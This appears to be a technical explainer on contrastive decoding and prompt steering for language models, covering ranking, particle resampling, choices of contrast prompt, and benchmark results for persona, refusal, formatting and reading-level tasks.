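Here λ is the guidance scale, so λ = 1 ranks answers by their ordinary log-probability under the preference. The paper's default of λ = 20 corresponds to α = 19, far above the strengths that work for token-by-token steering. The model writes every candidate without steering, and λ only affects how they are ranked, so even a very high λ can't produce garbled text if no candidate is garbled.

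In the simplest version, best-of-N sampling, the model generates 16 answers with the preference in its context. It then processes each finished answer in one more pass, without the preference. In the paper's example, a user wants enjoyable ways to study mathematics but dislikes games. Several candidates may answer the question well, but the score should favour one that suggests studying with other people over one that suggests a points system.

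In the two-token example, ranking would choose "a x" whenever it was among the candidates. Each candidate has a 45% chance of being "a x", so with four candidates ranking would choose it 91% of the time.

The second version is a tree search. The model extends several partial answers line by line, and the search uses the same score to decide which ones to continue. This concentrates computation on promising beginnings, but it brings back part of the original problem, because the unknown terms in REAR's derivation cancel only over a complete answer. For a partial answer, a term for what may follow remains, and the score omits it. In the two-token example, a and b would have equal scores after the first token. The search scores whole lines rather than single tokens, so it should miss less than token-by-token steering.

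Zhang, Wang and their coauthors tested both versions on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model. The first three columns below come from PrefEval, a benchmark of preferences that users state or imply earlier in a conversation. Multifaceted Bench checks answers against criteria written for each request, and Ping-Pong scores role-play.

| Method | Stated preference | Multiple choice | Implied preference | Multifaceted | Ping-Pong |
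|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 67.0 | 71.5 | 12.0 | 75.3 | 2.97 |
| Linear Alignment | 64.2 | 78.0 | 12.8 | 75.6 | 3.01 |
| Amulet | 68.5 | 70.4 | 13.1 | 75.4 | 2.87 |
| Generative reward model, best of 16 | 69.0 | 74.7 | 12.9 | 76.1 | 3.01 |
| REAR, best of 16 | 74.1 | 78.2 | 16.2 | 76.3 | 3.07 |
| REAR, tree search | 77.7 | 78.6 | 19.1 | 76.8 | 3.03 |

The generative reward model is the same Qwen model, prompted to classify each candidate as preferred or not. It chose from 16 candidates, as REAR's best-of-16 did, so this is the fairest comparison in the table. REAR scored 5.1 points higher on stated preferences and 3.3 higher on implied ones, but only 0.2 higher on Multifaceted Bench. The model's probabilities were apparently a better guide to the preference than its explicit judgment.

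The comparison with Linear Alignment and Amulet is less even because each generated one answer, while REAR selected from many. Linear Alignment nearly matched REAR on multiple choice but fell well behind on stated preferences, where the model had to write a full response. We would expect this pattern if the missing sum mattered, because a single-option answer leaves less to look ahead to, but REAR's extra candidates could also produce it.

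Best-of-16 took 14 times as long as greedy decoding, Linear Alignment 31 times, the tree search 48 times and Amulet 92 times. These figures reflect the software more than the methods. The REAR team ran its own method on vLLM and the two token-level methods on the code released with *Amulet*, and Linear Alignment should need only about twice the computation of ordinary decoding.

Ranking can only choose from what the model has written. If one answer in a thousand has the quality that the user wants, 16 samples will include one less than 2% of the time. When the researchers inserted five unrelated turns of conversation between a stated preference and the question, the greedy score fell from 67.0 to 13.3 and the tree search score fell from 77.7 to 33.4. Token-by-token steering doesn't have ranking's limit, because it changes what the model writes. The two are easy to combine by generating candidates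 with mild steering and then ranking them, although REAR's experiments used only unsteered candidates.

Length could also influence the ranking, because REAR adds up the contrasts without dividing by length. Under the steering context, the average contrast at each position is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the total tends to grow as an answer gets longer. At α = 19, a long answer that mentions the preference repeatedly could rank above a short one that simply respects it.

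### Does the model contain a preference reward?

The REAR ("realignment reward") paper also interprets its ranking score in terms of rewards. It argues that a model with a preference in its context maximises the sum of two rewards, one for answering the question and one for satisfying the preference. On this account, λ rescales the second reward, which training may have set too low.

The argument rests on a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where the objective is the average reward plus β times the entropy of the answers. The distribution that maximises this objective is proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the reward. Conversely, any distribution that gives every answer some probability is optimal if each answer's reward is β times its log-probability. This applies to a model that produces random letters as well as to a well-trained assistant.

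The paper applies this to the model without the preference to get a question reward, and to the model with the preference to get a combined reward. Its appendix then defines the preference reward as the difference between the two, up to scale, so the decomposition is true by definition. It would still hold if the added text were in a language the model couldn't read, and the "preference reward" would then consist of whatever that text changed.

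The difference includes every effect of the added text, such as a change in tone or length, so the decomposition doesn't show that the model holds a separate representation of how well an answer satisfies the user. Whether the difference tracks the preference has to be tested.

The content of the preference text clearly affects accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Greedy decoding without any preference text was right 74.6% of the time. Best-of-16 with REAR reached 82.6% with an instruction to be rigorous and double-check the result, 81.8% with a plain instruction to solve the problem step by step, and 74.8% with the instruction "You are a creative fiction writer". But the model also generated its candidates with that text in its context, so the fiction instruction could have made the candidates worse as well as the ranking. Ranking the same 16 candidates under each instruction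 would separate the two effects.

A more important baseline is λ = 1, which keeps the search and removes the contrast. The sweeps for best-of-16 and most of the tree searches started at λ = 3. Results changed little between 3 and 50, as we would expect at high values, where the contrast already dominates the ranking. For the tree search on Ping-Pong, the researchers instead tried values from 0.3 to 1.5. The best was λ = 1, which produced the score of 3.03 in the table above, so that gain over greedy decoding came entirely from the search. On the other benchmarks, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the search and how much from the contrast.

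### Correcting the answer while it is being written

The second remedy is sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods that develop several partial answers, called particles, in parallel and repeatedly drop the less promising ones. In the version that Chan and colleagues describe, the software samples each particle's next token from a convenient distribution and gives the particle a weight that records how far that distribution departs from the target. When the weights become too uneven, the software resamples by copying particles with high weights and discarding those with low ones.

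For context contrast, the convenient distribution would be the ordinary steered one. The weight then only has to restore what local normalisation removed. After each token, the software multiplies a particle's weight by the sum of the unnormalised scores at that position, which it already computes for the softmax.

Suppose we run ten particles on the two-token example. About five begin with a and five with b, and their weights stay equal because the scores for the first token sum to 1. At the second token, the scores sum to 8.11 after a and to 1 after b. The particles that began with a now have 89% of the total weight, which matches their share in the whole-answer optimum, and resampling copies particles in proportion to their weight. The method corrects the proportions only once the sums differ, rather than computing later scores in advance, so it works only if some particles took the right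 first token.

With more particles the result approaches the optimum, but the number required can be large. Plain importance sampling weights complete answers without resampling during generation. Chan and colleagues cite a theorem that it needs a number of samples exponential in the KL divergence between the target distribution and the one that produced the samples. Resampling during generation helps by moving computation to the better particles early.

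There is evidence that the correction can improve answers. Chan and colleagues combined two prompts to the same model on five tasks, using ten particles. The combination was more accurate than the better single prompt on most tasks, including writing database queries and solving school mathematics problems, but not on multiple-choice academic questions. When they multiplied the two predictions or took the smaller of them, closer approximations to the whole-answer target were mostly more accurate. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) also found that sampling without the weights approximates the whole-answer target significantly worse in every domain it tested.

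*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) is a counterexample. Its decoder multiplies the predictions a model makes after several separate chains of reasoning, again normalising at each token. Adding the weights and resampling changed the wording of the answers but mostly did not change their performance on the task, so the researchers kept the original decoder, which needs less compute. Performance possibly changed little because the chains of reasoning had already settled the content of the answer, so later tokens would reveal little more.

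A closer approximation to the target isn't always an improvement either. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) examines how power sampling can fail, using the ideal whole-answer target as its reference to keep approximation errors out of the analysis. With context contrast, the target itself doesn't measure quality.

These experiments also don't test amplifying a contrast, which is harder because it involves a ratio with no upper limit. They multiply predictions or sharpen a single one, and *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026), whose method is closer to guidance, interpolates between a model's predictions with and without a hint. In the four-token example at α = 2, the unnormalised scores sum to 13.1, of which the implausible token D contributes 10. Every particle at that position would have its weight multiplied by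 13.1, including those that drew a sensible token, and resampling would favour them over particles elsewhere for no good reason. The plausibility constraint reduces the sum to 3.1, so anyone who tries this correction should apply the constraint before computing the weights.

With ten particles and two contexts, the model runs 20 times per token, compared with twice for ordinary steering. Best-of-10 ranking generates the same number of answers but uses the contrast context only once per finished answer. It also works on serving software that can't combine two contexts during generation, so it is the easier remedy to try first.

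## Choosing the two contexts

The contrast context determines what steering amplifies. If it is empty, a text's context contrast is its PMI with the steering context. If it is another text, the contrast is a difference between two PMIs, because the log p(y) terms cancel:

log p(y|c₁) − log p(y|c₂) = PMI(y; c₁) − PMI(y; c₂)

Any effect that c₁ and c₂ have in common drops out. A word with a high contrast is then evidence for c₁ over c₂.

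There are five main options. Some of the example pairs below come from papers and others are invented.

| Contrast context | Steering text | Contrast text | What the difference contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "I am a toddler." | none | everything the description changes |
| Default prompt | "You are a six-year-old." | "You are a helpful assistant." | what the role changes in the usual assistant |
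| Opposite | "I am of low STEM proficiency." | "I am of high STEM proficiency." | the level, without the shared topic |
| Mismatched | "I am a vegetarian." | "I am a cyclist." | what is specific to this user |
| Previous version | "You are an expert chemist. Check the units." | "You are an expert chemist." | what the latest edit changed |

An empty contrast context needs no writing, but some chat templates insert a default system prompt when the caller omits one, so it is worth checking the formatted text. Using a default prompt as the contrast, as Dong and colleagues did, gives both inputs a system prompt. An opposite prompt sets a baseline further from the target prompt. For example, if a bot should refuse off-topic requests, the default assistant might answer some of them, while the opposite prompt would tell the model to answer them all.

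A mismatched context still includes a description from the user and changes only its content. The contrast also steers answers away from whatever the mismatched description mentions, which would be cycling for the pair in the table. Averaging the log-probabilities under several mismatched contexts would weaken this effect, but each added context requires another run of the model. Mismatched contexts can also serve as negative examples in training.

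*Instructive Decoding* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared several kinds of contrast on the same models. Its method subtracts a weighted prediction under a distorted instruction from the prediction under the real one. The comparison covered 119 tasks that the models had not seen in training. With ordinary prompting, the average Rouge-L score, which measures overlap with a reference answer, was 45.1 across four models with 0.8 to 11 billion parameters. Using a truncated and shuffled instruction as the contrast raised it to 45.9, and using either no instruction or a single random word raised it to 46.1. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from an opposite instruction, such as "Always respond with the opposite of what you're asked. You never get it right."

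The random word therefore gave about three quarters of the opposite prompt's gain. Most of the benefit apparently came from subtracting what the models would write without a usable instruction. The meaning of the contrast prompt added little, and the type of task mattered more. On OpenSNI-7B, one of the models, all four contrasts reduced the score on word analogies from 43 to about 35 and on coherence tasks from 52 to about 43.

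### Differences that nobody intended

Two prompts usually differ in length, topic, wording and format as well as in the intended trait, and the subtraction can't tell these differences apart. He and colleagues point out that "I am of low STEM proficiency" also makes science and technology a subject of the conversation, so every STEM-related answer becomes likelier. Contrasting it with "I am of high STEM proficiency" cancels the topic. Some invented probabilities show how:

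| Word | No description | Low proficiency | High proficiency | Contrast with nothing | Contrast with high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "physics" | 1% | 4% | 4% | +1.39 | 0 |
| "simple" | 2% | 6% | 1% | +1.10 | +1.79 |

With an empty contrast context, steering would favour "physics" more than "simple". With the opposite context, it favours only "simple". The answer can still mention physics because the topic affects the ordinary log-probability under the steering context, but raising α no longer amplifies that effect. He et al. recommend pairs of opposite contexts for estimating how strongly a finished text reflects a trait, and the same arithmetic applies when generating text.

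Opposite contexts can introduce their own confound. If the model gives more accurate answers to people with high proficiency, subtracting its predictions for them could also penalise accuracy.

Reversing the sign of α is a poor substitute for writing the opposite description. He et al. found that a negative α with the low-proficiency description had a weaker effect than a positive α with the high-proficiency one.

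The obvious way to control for format is to put the same formatting instruction in both prompts. This works only if the instruction has the same effect in both. Suppose it changes a token's log-probability by d₁ under the steering context and by d₂ under the contrast context. The steered score then changes by

(1 + α)d₁ − αd₂ = d₁ + α(d₁ − d₂)

At α = 1, an instruction in both prompts that adds 1 to the score under the steering context and 2 under the contrast context has no effect on the steered score. If only the steering prompt contains the instruction, its effect is (1 + α)d₁, which is twice its normal effect when α = 1.

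Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Contrast*, observed both problems in models that answer questions about photos. The decoding method subtracts the prediction for a distorted copy of the photo, so that answers depend more on what the photo shows. The models were meant to abstain when they could not tell the answer, but with the standard method, nine models abstained only 3 times in 21,816 answers about dishes of food. Putting an instruction to abstain in both inputs helped less than expected. The distorted photo already made the models less certain, so they usually responded more strongly to the instruction there, and the subtraction removed that response. When the instruction was only in the input with the original photo, one model abstained on about three quarters of all questions, often without reason.

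Their remedy uses three runs. The first has the original photo and the instruction. The second has the original photo and the third has the distorted one, both without the instruction. α multiplies only the difference between the second and third runs, so the instruction has exactly its normal effect, d₁, whatever the value of α. The plausibility constraint also has to use the first run, because none of the abstention tokens the researchers examined passed the constraint without the instruction.

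Generation took 1.41 times as long as with two runs. On 512 questions from blind users, the two versions of the method beat the strongest baseline for each model by an average of 7.4 and 8.4 points. The score credits correct answers and justified abstentions. Most of the baselines had no instruction to abstain, so part of this margin probably comes from the instruction. The same arrangement should work for text, with a rule such as "Answer in one sentence" included in the first run and left out of the other two.

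### Explicit opposites across many behaviours

Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PromptCD*, write a positive and a negative prompt for each behaviour they want to strengthen. The positive prompt asks for the behaviour, and the negative prompt suppresses it or asks for a competing one. To make a model follow a supplied document, they suggest the positive prompt "Please answer the question faithfully based on the provided context" and the negative prompt "Please answer the question based on your own parametric knowledge". Parametric knowledge is what the model learned in training. The two prompts have the same length and the same opening, which removes some accidental differences between them.

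The software adds each prompt to the question and ranks tokens by s − 0.5c, where s and c are the log-probabilities under the positive and negative prompts. This ranking is the same as with α = 1. The software also applies a plausibility constraint based on the positive prompt.

A preliminary study with Llama-2-7B-chat shows why a prompt alone can fail. In one test, the model was given a false statement that the official language of France is English, then had to name the official language of Marcellin Champagnat's country. The positive prompt and the false statement together raised the logit of "English" from 12.2 to 17.1 and lowered that of "French" from 19.3 to 17.6. This shifted the gap by 6.5 towards "English", but the logit of "French" was still 0.5 higher. With the original condition as the contrast context, a strength of about 0.08 would be enough to change the answer.

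Bi and colleagues also found that negative prompts made the remembered answer more likely while hardly affecting the document's answer. Positive prompts mainly made the document's answer more likely. An opposite prompt can therefore add information that an empty contrast context lacks.

The table below gives results for four open chat models on three kinds of behaviour. The first three score columns use the Natural Questions dataset and show the percentage of answers that agree with a document contradicting the model's knowledge. "Better prompt" is the higher score of two prompts from earlier work instructing the model to rely on the document. TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, here with multiple-choice questions. SafeEdit measures how often a model responds safely to adversarial requests.

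| Model | Document: ordinary | Document: better prompt | Document: PromptCD | TruthfulQA: ordinary | TruthfulQA: PromptCD | SafeEdit: ordinary | SafeEdit: PromptCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 43.4 | 74.6 | 76.0 | 33.7 | 42.6 | 40.6 | 96.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.9 | 74.4 | 72.7 | 32.0 | 49.2 | 12.2 | 95.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.2 | 73.4 | 86.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 | 9.9 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.4 | 82.6 | 90.4 | 46.9 | 55.0 | 17.6 | 76.0 |

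Most of the improvement in following documents came from prompting. PromptCD scored higher than the better prompt by an average of 5.1 points on Natural Questions, 1.2 on a second dataset of conflicting documents (ConFiQA) and 3.2 on a third (CoConflictQA). On TruthfulQA, it beat the best of three other methods by 1.0 to 7.7 points. Two of these methods (DoLa and SLED) contrast or track predictions from different layers, and the third (RECITE) has the model recite relevant facts before answering.

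The safety gains are much larger but harder to interpret, because PromptCD was compared with the original model and two methods that edit its weights, but not with the positive prompt alone. A prompt that tells the model to refuse harmful requests could account for much of the increase. One of the editing methods, DINM, made Llama-3 safer than PromptCD did, scoring 99.3%, but it reduced a measure of fluency from 7.46 to 1.50, while PromptCD reduced it to 5.95.

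The ablations covered steering strength and the plausibility constraint, but not the wording of the prompts. On Llama-2, the researchers tried subtraction weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 (α = 0.25, 1 and 4), and 0.5 was best for all three behaviours. Average agreement with the document was 77.3%, 78.9% and 70.5% respectively, compared with 76.8% for the better prompt alone, so the strongest setting was worse than not steering.

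Removing the constraint did more damage, lowering the proportion of Natural Questions responses that contained either the document's answer or the remembered one from 78–92% to 31–62%, depending on the model. Steering with the constraint took 1.65 to 1.79 times as long per token as ordinary decoding.

For questions about images, PromptCD compares attention, the weights that show which parts of the image the model uses. It divides the attention map for the question by the map for "Write a general description of the image", then crops the image to the regions that stand out. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on a test of small visual details rose from 38.7% to 66.5%. This shows that a generic prompt can be a useful baseline, but it isn't evidence about steering tokens, because the method changes the image the model receives.

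### What to subtract, and for how many tokens

A translation prompt has two parts, an instruction and a sentence to translate, so the contrast context can leave out either one. Sia and colleagues compared subtracting the prediction given only the instruction with subtracting the prediction given only the English sentence. They also tried two schedules for the subtraction. One recomputes the subtracted prediction after every token, with the translation so far included in the context, and gives it a constant weight of 0.1. The other, their Anti-LM method, computes the prediction once, before the translation begins, and subtracts it with a weight of 0.3 for the first token, 0.09 for the second and 0.027 for the third.

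The table shows BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation, for translation from English to Portuguese. Beam search keeps several partial translations at each step, here five.

| Subtracted context | Schedule | XGLM-2.9B, greedy | XGLM-2.9B, beam | XGLM-7.5B, greedy | XGLM-7.5B, beam | Llama-2-7B, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 9.0 | 5.9 | 14.4 | 3.7 | 35.7 |
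| Instruction | every token | 14.7 | 7.4 | 24.1 | 14.2 | 35.5 |
| English sentence | every token | 12.9 | 14.8 | 21.4 | 10.2 | 35.9 |
| Instruction | once, fading | 18.2 | 19.8 | 25.4 | 26.8 | 35.4 |
| English sentence | once, fading | 19.6 | 23.2 | 24.7 | 27.0 | 35.6 |

The schedule made a bigger difference than the choice of text in most of these comparisons. After an English sentence alone, a model tends to continue in English, and penalising that continuation at the start helps it switch languages. Once the translation is under way, the model also predicts good Portuguese from a contrast context that includes the translation so far, so further subtraction penalises words that belong in the translation. But the schedules also start from different weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of duration.

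Nearly all the gain came from sentences that the models had failed to translate, either by continuing in English or by writing nothing. Among the others, about as many translations got worse as got better. This explains why Llama-2, the strongest model in the table, gained almost nothing. Four decay curves gave similar scores, so the exact rate of fading mattered little. Computing the subtracted prediction once also avoids running the model twice for every token, so this schedule is worth trying when the first few words determine the behaviour, as they do for the language of an answer. A persona or a reading level has to persist through the whole answer and probably needs a contrast at every token.

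### Contrasting successive versions of a prompt

*EMO* (Xia, Tang and Deng, 2026) uses a contrast context that changes as the prompt improves. For each question, the model first answers with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." A larger model scores and criticises the response without seeing the correct answer, and the software uses the criticism to rewrite the system prompt. The new prompt might name a field of expertise, a line of reasoning and some mistakes to avoid. The model then answers again, with the new prompt as the steering context and the previous one as the contrast context. After four rounds, the software returns the highest-scoring response.

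The steering rule also differs from the α formula. For each token, it subtracts the position's average contrast from the token's contrast, multiplies the difference by the token's probability under the new prompt, and adds 2.4 times the product to the token's logit. The logits of unlikely tokens therefore change very little. In the earlier four-token example, B would rise from 30% to 55% and overtake A, while the implausible D would stay at about 0.1% even without a plausibility constraint. EMO still applies one, with a threshold of 0.1.

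The averages below cover eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, all using greedy decoding. AIME, GSM8K and MATH-500 are mathematics tests, GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro covers 14 academic subjects.

| Method | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 12.1 | 41.9 | 85.9 | 60.9 | 58.3 |
| Rewritten prompts | 23.3 | 49.3 | 90.3 | 71.3 | 62.8 |
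| Rewritten prompts with contrast | 26.7 | 49.5 | 90.3 | 71.6 | 66.6 |

The full method gained 9.1 points over the starting prompt, but only 1.5 points came from the contrast. The rest came from rewriting prompts and selecting among five responses. Adding the contrast improved scores on 25 of 40 combinations of model and test, left them unchanged on 4 and lowered them on 11. All eight models gained on MMLU-Pro, while the two Llama models lost 5 to 6 points on GPQA-Diamond. Both tests are multiple-choice, so the answer format doesn't explain the difference.

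Xia and colleagues also compared EMO with best-of-9 sampling, which uses about as many model runs, not counting the judge and the rewriting. On MMLU-Pro with Llama-3.1-8B, EMO scored 68.2% and best-of-9 scored 62.5%, but the two were about equal on GPQA-Diamond with Qwen3-8B. They didn't test rewriting alone in this comparison, so we can't tell from it what the contrast contributed.

A better prompt can still produce a harmful contrast. In an example from the paper, a new prompt raises the correct token's probability from 20% to 25% and a wrong token's from 30% to 65%. Because the wrong token's probability rises by a larger ratio, the α formula at α = 1 would lower the correct token's to 18%, below its 20% under the old prompt. Comparing the two prompts under ordinary decoding would not reveal this problem.

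### Writing and testing a pair

Most of these problems show up in the token probabilities, so we can test a pair of contexts before generating any steered answers. The test below needs only the two runs that steering already uses.

1. **Write the contrast prompt by editing the steering prompt.** Change as few words as possible, and keep the length, layout, language and topic the same. For a description of a beginner, "I am new to chemistry" and "I am an expert in chemistry" make a better pair than the first sentence and an empty prompt.

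2. **Inspect the tokens that shift most.** Generate ordinary answers under the steering prompt for a few dozen varied requests, including some where the trait should make no difference. Run each answer under both prompts and record the contrast of every token that passes the plausibility constraint. Multiply each contrast by the token's probability under the steering prompt, so that rare tokens don't dominate, and read the highest and lowest results in their sentences. For the chemistry pair, we would hope to see everyday words and explanations near the top. If the top tokens are instead emojis, bullet points or words copied from the prompt, the pair needs rewriting.

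3. **Swap in a neutral paraphrase.** Reword the steering prompt without changing its meaning, for example to "I have never studied chemistry before", and score the same answers again. Tokens that shifted under the first wording but not the second were probably responding to the wording. Do the same for the contrast prompt.

4. **Contrast two prompts that mean the same.** Use the original steering prompt and its paraphrase as the pair. The shift should almost disappear. It won't be exactly zero, so compare the average KL divergence per token with that of the real pair. If the real pair averages 0.30 and the paraphrases 0.03, wording alone probably explains little of the shift. If the paraphrases average 0.20, much of what α amplifies may be wording.

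5. **Generate a few answers with the paraphrase pair at the planned strength.** They should read like ordinary answers under the steering prompt. If they are noticeably more childish, longer or less accurate, reduce α or rewrite the prompts before testing the real pair.

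## Steering by system prompt, persona or user description

Dong and colleagues tested how much contrasting a custom prompt with a default one helps chat models follow the custom prompt. They used five open models: Qwen-2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3.1-32B. Each model did five tasks at contrast strengths of 0, 1 and 2. One task requires only careful formatting, which suits a helpful assistant. The other four require behaviour that the models' training discourages, such as refusing to help or failing at arithmetic.

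The table covers every task except refusals. Each cell gives the results at α = 0, 1 and 2. Lower values are better for the weak student and the reading-grade error.

| Model | Formatting (%) | Persona score | Weak student (% correct) | Strong student (% correct) | Reading-grade error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.8 / 65.0 / 60.3 | 0.60 / 0.71 / 0.73 | 88.0 / 46.5 / 30.0 | 91.0 / 89.5 / 83.0 | 2.80 / 2.23 / 2.10 |
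| Qwen-2.5-14B | 66.9 / 68.0 / 61.0 | 0.69 / 0.76 / 0.80 | 91.0 / 31.5 / 11.0 | 92.5 / 90.0 / 75.5 | 3.36 / 2.09 / 1.78 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68.3 / 70.4 / 65.6 | 0.76 / 0.80 / 0.83 | 94.5 / 44.5 / 21.5 | 95.0 / 96.5 / 83.0 | 2.74 / 2.39 / 2.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8 / 80.3 / 76.7 | 0.76 / 0.82 / 0.87 | 43.0 / 12.5 / 12.5 | 83.5 / 75.5 / 65.5 | 1.66 / 1.46 / 1.39 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 78.9 / 81.5 / 73.9 | 0.83 / 0.88 / 0.91 | 19.0 / 13.0 / 10.5 | 89.0 / 88.0 / 81.5 | 3.13 / 2.70 / 2.55 |

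The formatting scores are strict accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas or writing at least 300 words. The researchers moved these instructions from the user's message into a system prompt, which changed the scores by at most about 0.3 points. At α = 1, all five models improved, by 1.1 to 8.5 points (3.1 on average). At α = 2, four of the five did worse than with ordinary prompting.

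The paper's text presents the results more favourably than its tables do. It gives the average formatting gain as 5.2 points and says that models with lower starting scores benefited most, but in the table the two models with the lowest starting scores gained the least.

The gain also depends on the wording of the rules in the system prompt. Dong and colleagues tried five wordings with Qwen-2.5-7B. Strict accuracy ranged from 56.8% to 63.8% without steering and from 65.0% to 68.6% at α = 1. The wording that did best without steering gained only 1.2 points, while the one that did worst gained almost 12 and had the highest accuracy with steering. The main results for this model use the wording with the smallest gain, so they may understate how much steering can help.

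### Refusing off-topic requests

A company might want its medical chatbot to turn down questions about quantum mechanics. OffTopicEval tests this kind of restriction in 21 subject areas. For each area, Dong and colleagues used 50 legitimate questions and 50 off-topic ones, and added off-topic questions designed to trick the model into answering. They compared the default prompt with an opposite prompt, such as "You are an overly helpful assistant that answers every question regardless of your role."

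Each cell below gives the percentage for ordinary prompting, then for the default contrast, then for the opposite contrast, both at α = 2.

| Model | Accepts legitimate questions | Refuses off-topic questions | Refuses adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 / 25.1 / 76.1 | 65.5 / 86.0 / 54.2 | 35.1 / 62.2 / 24.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 88.8 / 75.0 / 92.9 | 33.1 / 59.2 / 46.5 | 44.7 / 67.3 / 35.1 |
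| Qwen-2.5-32B | 90.4 / 73.1 / 93.6 | 51.9 / 78.6 / 64.6 | 17.7 / 43.2 / 15.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.9 / 43.9 / 97.1 | 17.9 / 80.7 / 55.3 | 1.4 / 30.4 / 3.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 80.3 / 61.0 / 93.8 | 50.3 / 77.2 / 54.0 | 13.5 / 29.9 / 12.6 |

The default contrast raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on off-topic questions from 18% to 81%, but it also cut the model's acceptance of legitimate questions from 99% to 44%. Acceptance fell in all five models, although the researchers describe it in their text as stable or even rising.

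For example, suppose that on a legitimate medical question, the model has a 10% chance of opening with a refusal under the medical prompt and a 0.1% chance under the default prompt. With ordinary greedy decoding, the model answers the question. But the refusal is a hundred times as likely under the medical prompt, so at α = 1 its probability rises to about 92%. With greedy decoding, the model would start refusing at an α of about 0.47. A default assistant almost never refuses a harmless question, so even a slight tendency to refuse under the medical prompt produces a large contrast.

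With the opposite prompt, Llama still accepted 97% of legitimate questions, and its refusal rate for off-topic ones rose to 55%. At α = 3, the figures were 96% and 63%. This is a much better trade-off for most chatbots. Qwen-2.5-7B, however, accepted more legitimate questions than with ordinary prompting but refused fewer off-topic ones, so the contrast apparently made it more likely to answer questions of either kind.

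Steering against the opposite prompt did not produce more refusals than steering against the default prompt, even though the opposite prompt explicitly rules refusals out. Mentioning a role and questions outside that role may make a refusal more likely than under the default prompt. The contrast for refusing would then be smaller, and with Qwen-2.5-7B it may have been negative. Scoring a few refusals under both prompts would test this without generating any steered answers.

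In Dong and colleagues' results, the opposite prompt lowered refusal of adversarial questions in four of the five models, though only by small amounts in two of them. The default contrast raised refusal by 16 to 29 points in all five. These results are evidence against the paper's claim that the opposite prompt is particularly helpful against such questions.

Which contrast is better therefore depends on what users ask the chatbot. If 95% of requests to the Llama chatbot were legitimate and the rest were ordinary off-topic questions, it would handle 94.8% of requests correctly with ordinary prompting, 45.7% with the default contrast at α = 2 and 95.0% with the opposite contrast. If half of the requests were off-topic, the figures would be 58.4%, 62.3% and 76.2%. The default contrast does better than the opposite one at α = 2 (49.0 to 45.2) on the benchmark's own summary score, which weights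 acceptance and refusal equally and counts adversarial questions as half of the refusals.

### Personas, weak students and reading levels

In the persona task, the model receives statements about a person and then answers questions about personality, politics, ethics and attitudes to risk. The score in the first table measures how far a single statement can move the answers in either direction. It rose with α in every model.

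However, five statements without steering gave higher scores than one statement at α = 2 in every model. With five statements, the unsteered scores ranged from 0.85 for Qwen-2.5-7B to 0.93 for Olmo. Adding four sentences takes much less compute than running the model twice, so it makes sense to try that first. Steering with all five statements raised the scores by another 0.02 to 0.06.

The size of the persona gains is also uncertain. The appendix's breakdown by topic gives Qwen-2.5-7B overall scores of 0.77 without steering and 0.82 at α = 2, instead of 0.60 and 0.73. For Llama, it gives a score of 1.01 at α = 2, although the scale should stop at 1.

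In the student task, the model solves school mathematics problems while playing either a strong or a weak student. With ordinary prompting, Qwen-2.5-14B was right 91% of the time as a weak student and 92.5% as a strong one. At α = 1, the weak student's accuracy fell to 31.5%, while the strong student's was still 90%. Raising α to 2 lowered the weak student's accuracy further, to 11%, but also lowered the strong student's to 75.5%.

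Averaged over the five models, setting α = 1 lowered the weak student's accuracy by 37.5 points and the strong student's by 2.3. Raising α to 2 lowered them by a further 12.5 and 10.2 points. This second increase reduced accuracy almost as much for the strong student, which is supposed to do well, as for the weak one, so some of the weak student's additional errors may come from general damage to the model's performance.

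A low score doesn't show that the model is simulating a student convincingly either. Real students who struggle with fractions make particular mistakes, and they don't usually get nine in ten problems wrong. The score measures only the number of errors, not whether they resemble a student's, so a teacher training with such a simulation would also need to look at the errors themselves.

For the reading-level task, the models wrote essays as if they were people aged 6, 12, 18 and 25. The error in the first table is the average distance from the target on the Flesch–Kincaid scale, which estimates a school grade from the length of words and sentences. At α = 2, this error fell by 47% for Qwen-2.5-14B and by 10% to 25% for the other models. On the Gunning fog index, another readability formula, the error fell more, by 39% to 61%.

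These averages combine essays that stayed too difficult with essays that became too easy. With a short description of a six-year-old, Qwen-2.5-14B's essays dropped from grade 8.2 to grade 6.6, still far above the target of 2. With one description of an 18-year-old, they dropped from grade 14.4 to 9.1, when the target was 12. The contrast makes the writing simpler but contains no information about how simple it should be.

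### Strengthening a user description

He and colleagues used descriptions of the user instead of roles for the model, and their contrast context had no description. In their main study, 15 people rated 70 answers about films. Each request combined a film with a favourite genre, often a poor match, such as *Blade Runner 2049* for someone who enjoys comedies. Each of the 14 combinations had one answer at each of α = −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, which participants saw in random order.

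Participants rated how personalised each answer was on a scale from 1 to 5, and their ratings rose with α, with a strong rank correlation of 0.67. But the answers at α = −1 did not reflect the user's taste at all, so part of this correlation comes from including the user description, which ordinary prompting also does. Participants were also told that they didn't have to consider whether an answer was factually correct.

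In the *Blade Runner* answers, the model still explained at α = 1 and 2 that the film isn't a comedy. At α = 3, it called one actor's delivery over-the-top and campy and said he provided comic relief in a dark film. A participant could reasonably rate this answer as highly personalised, even though a comedy fan who watched the film because of it might be disappointed.

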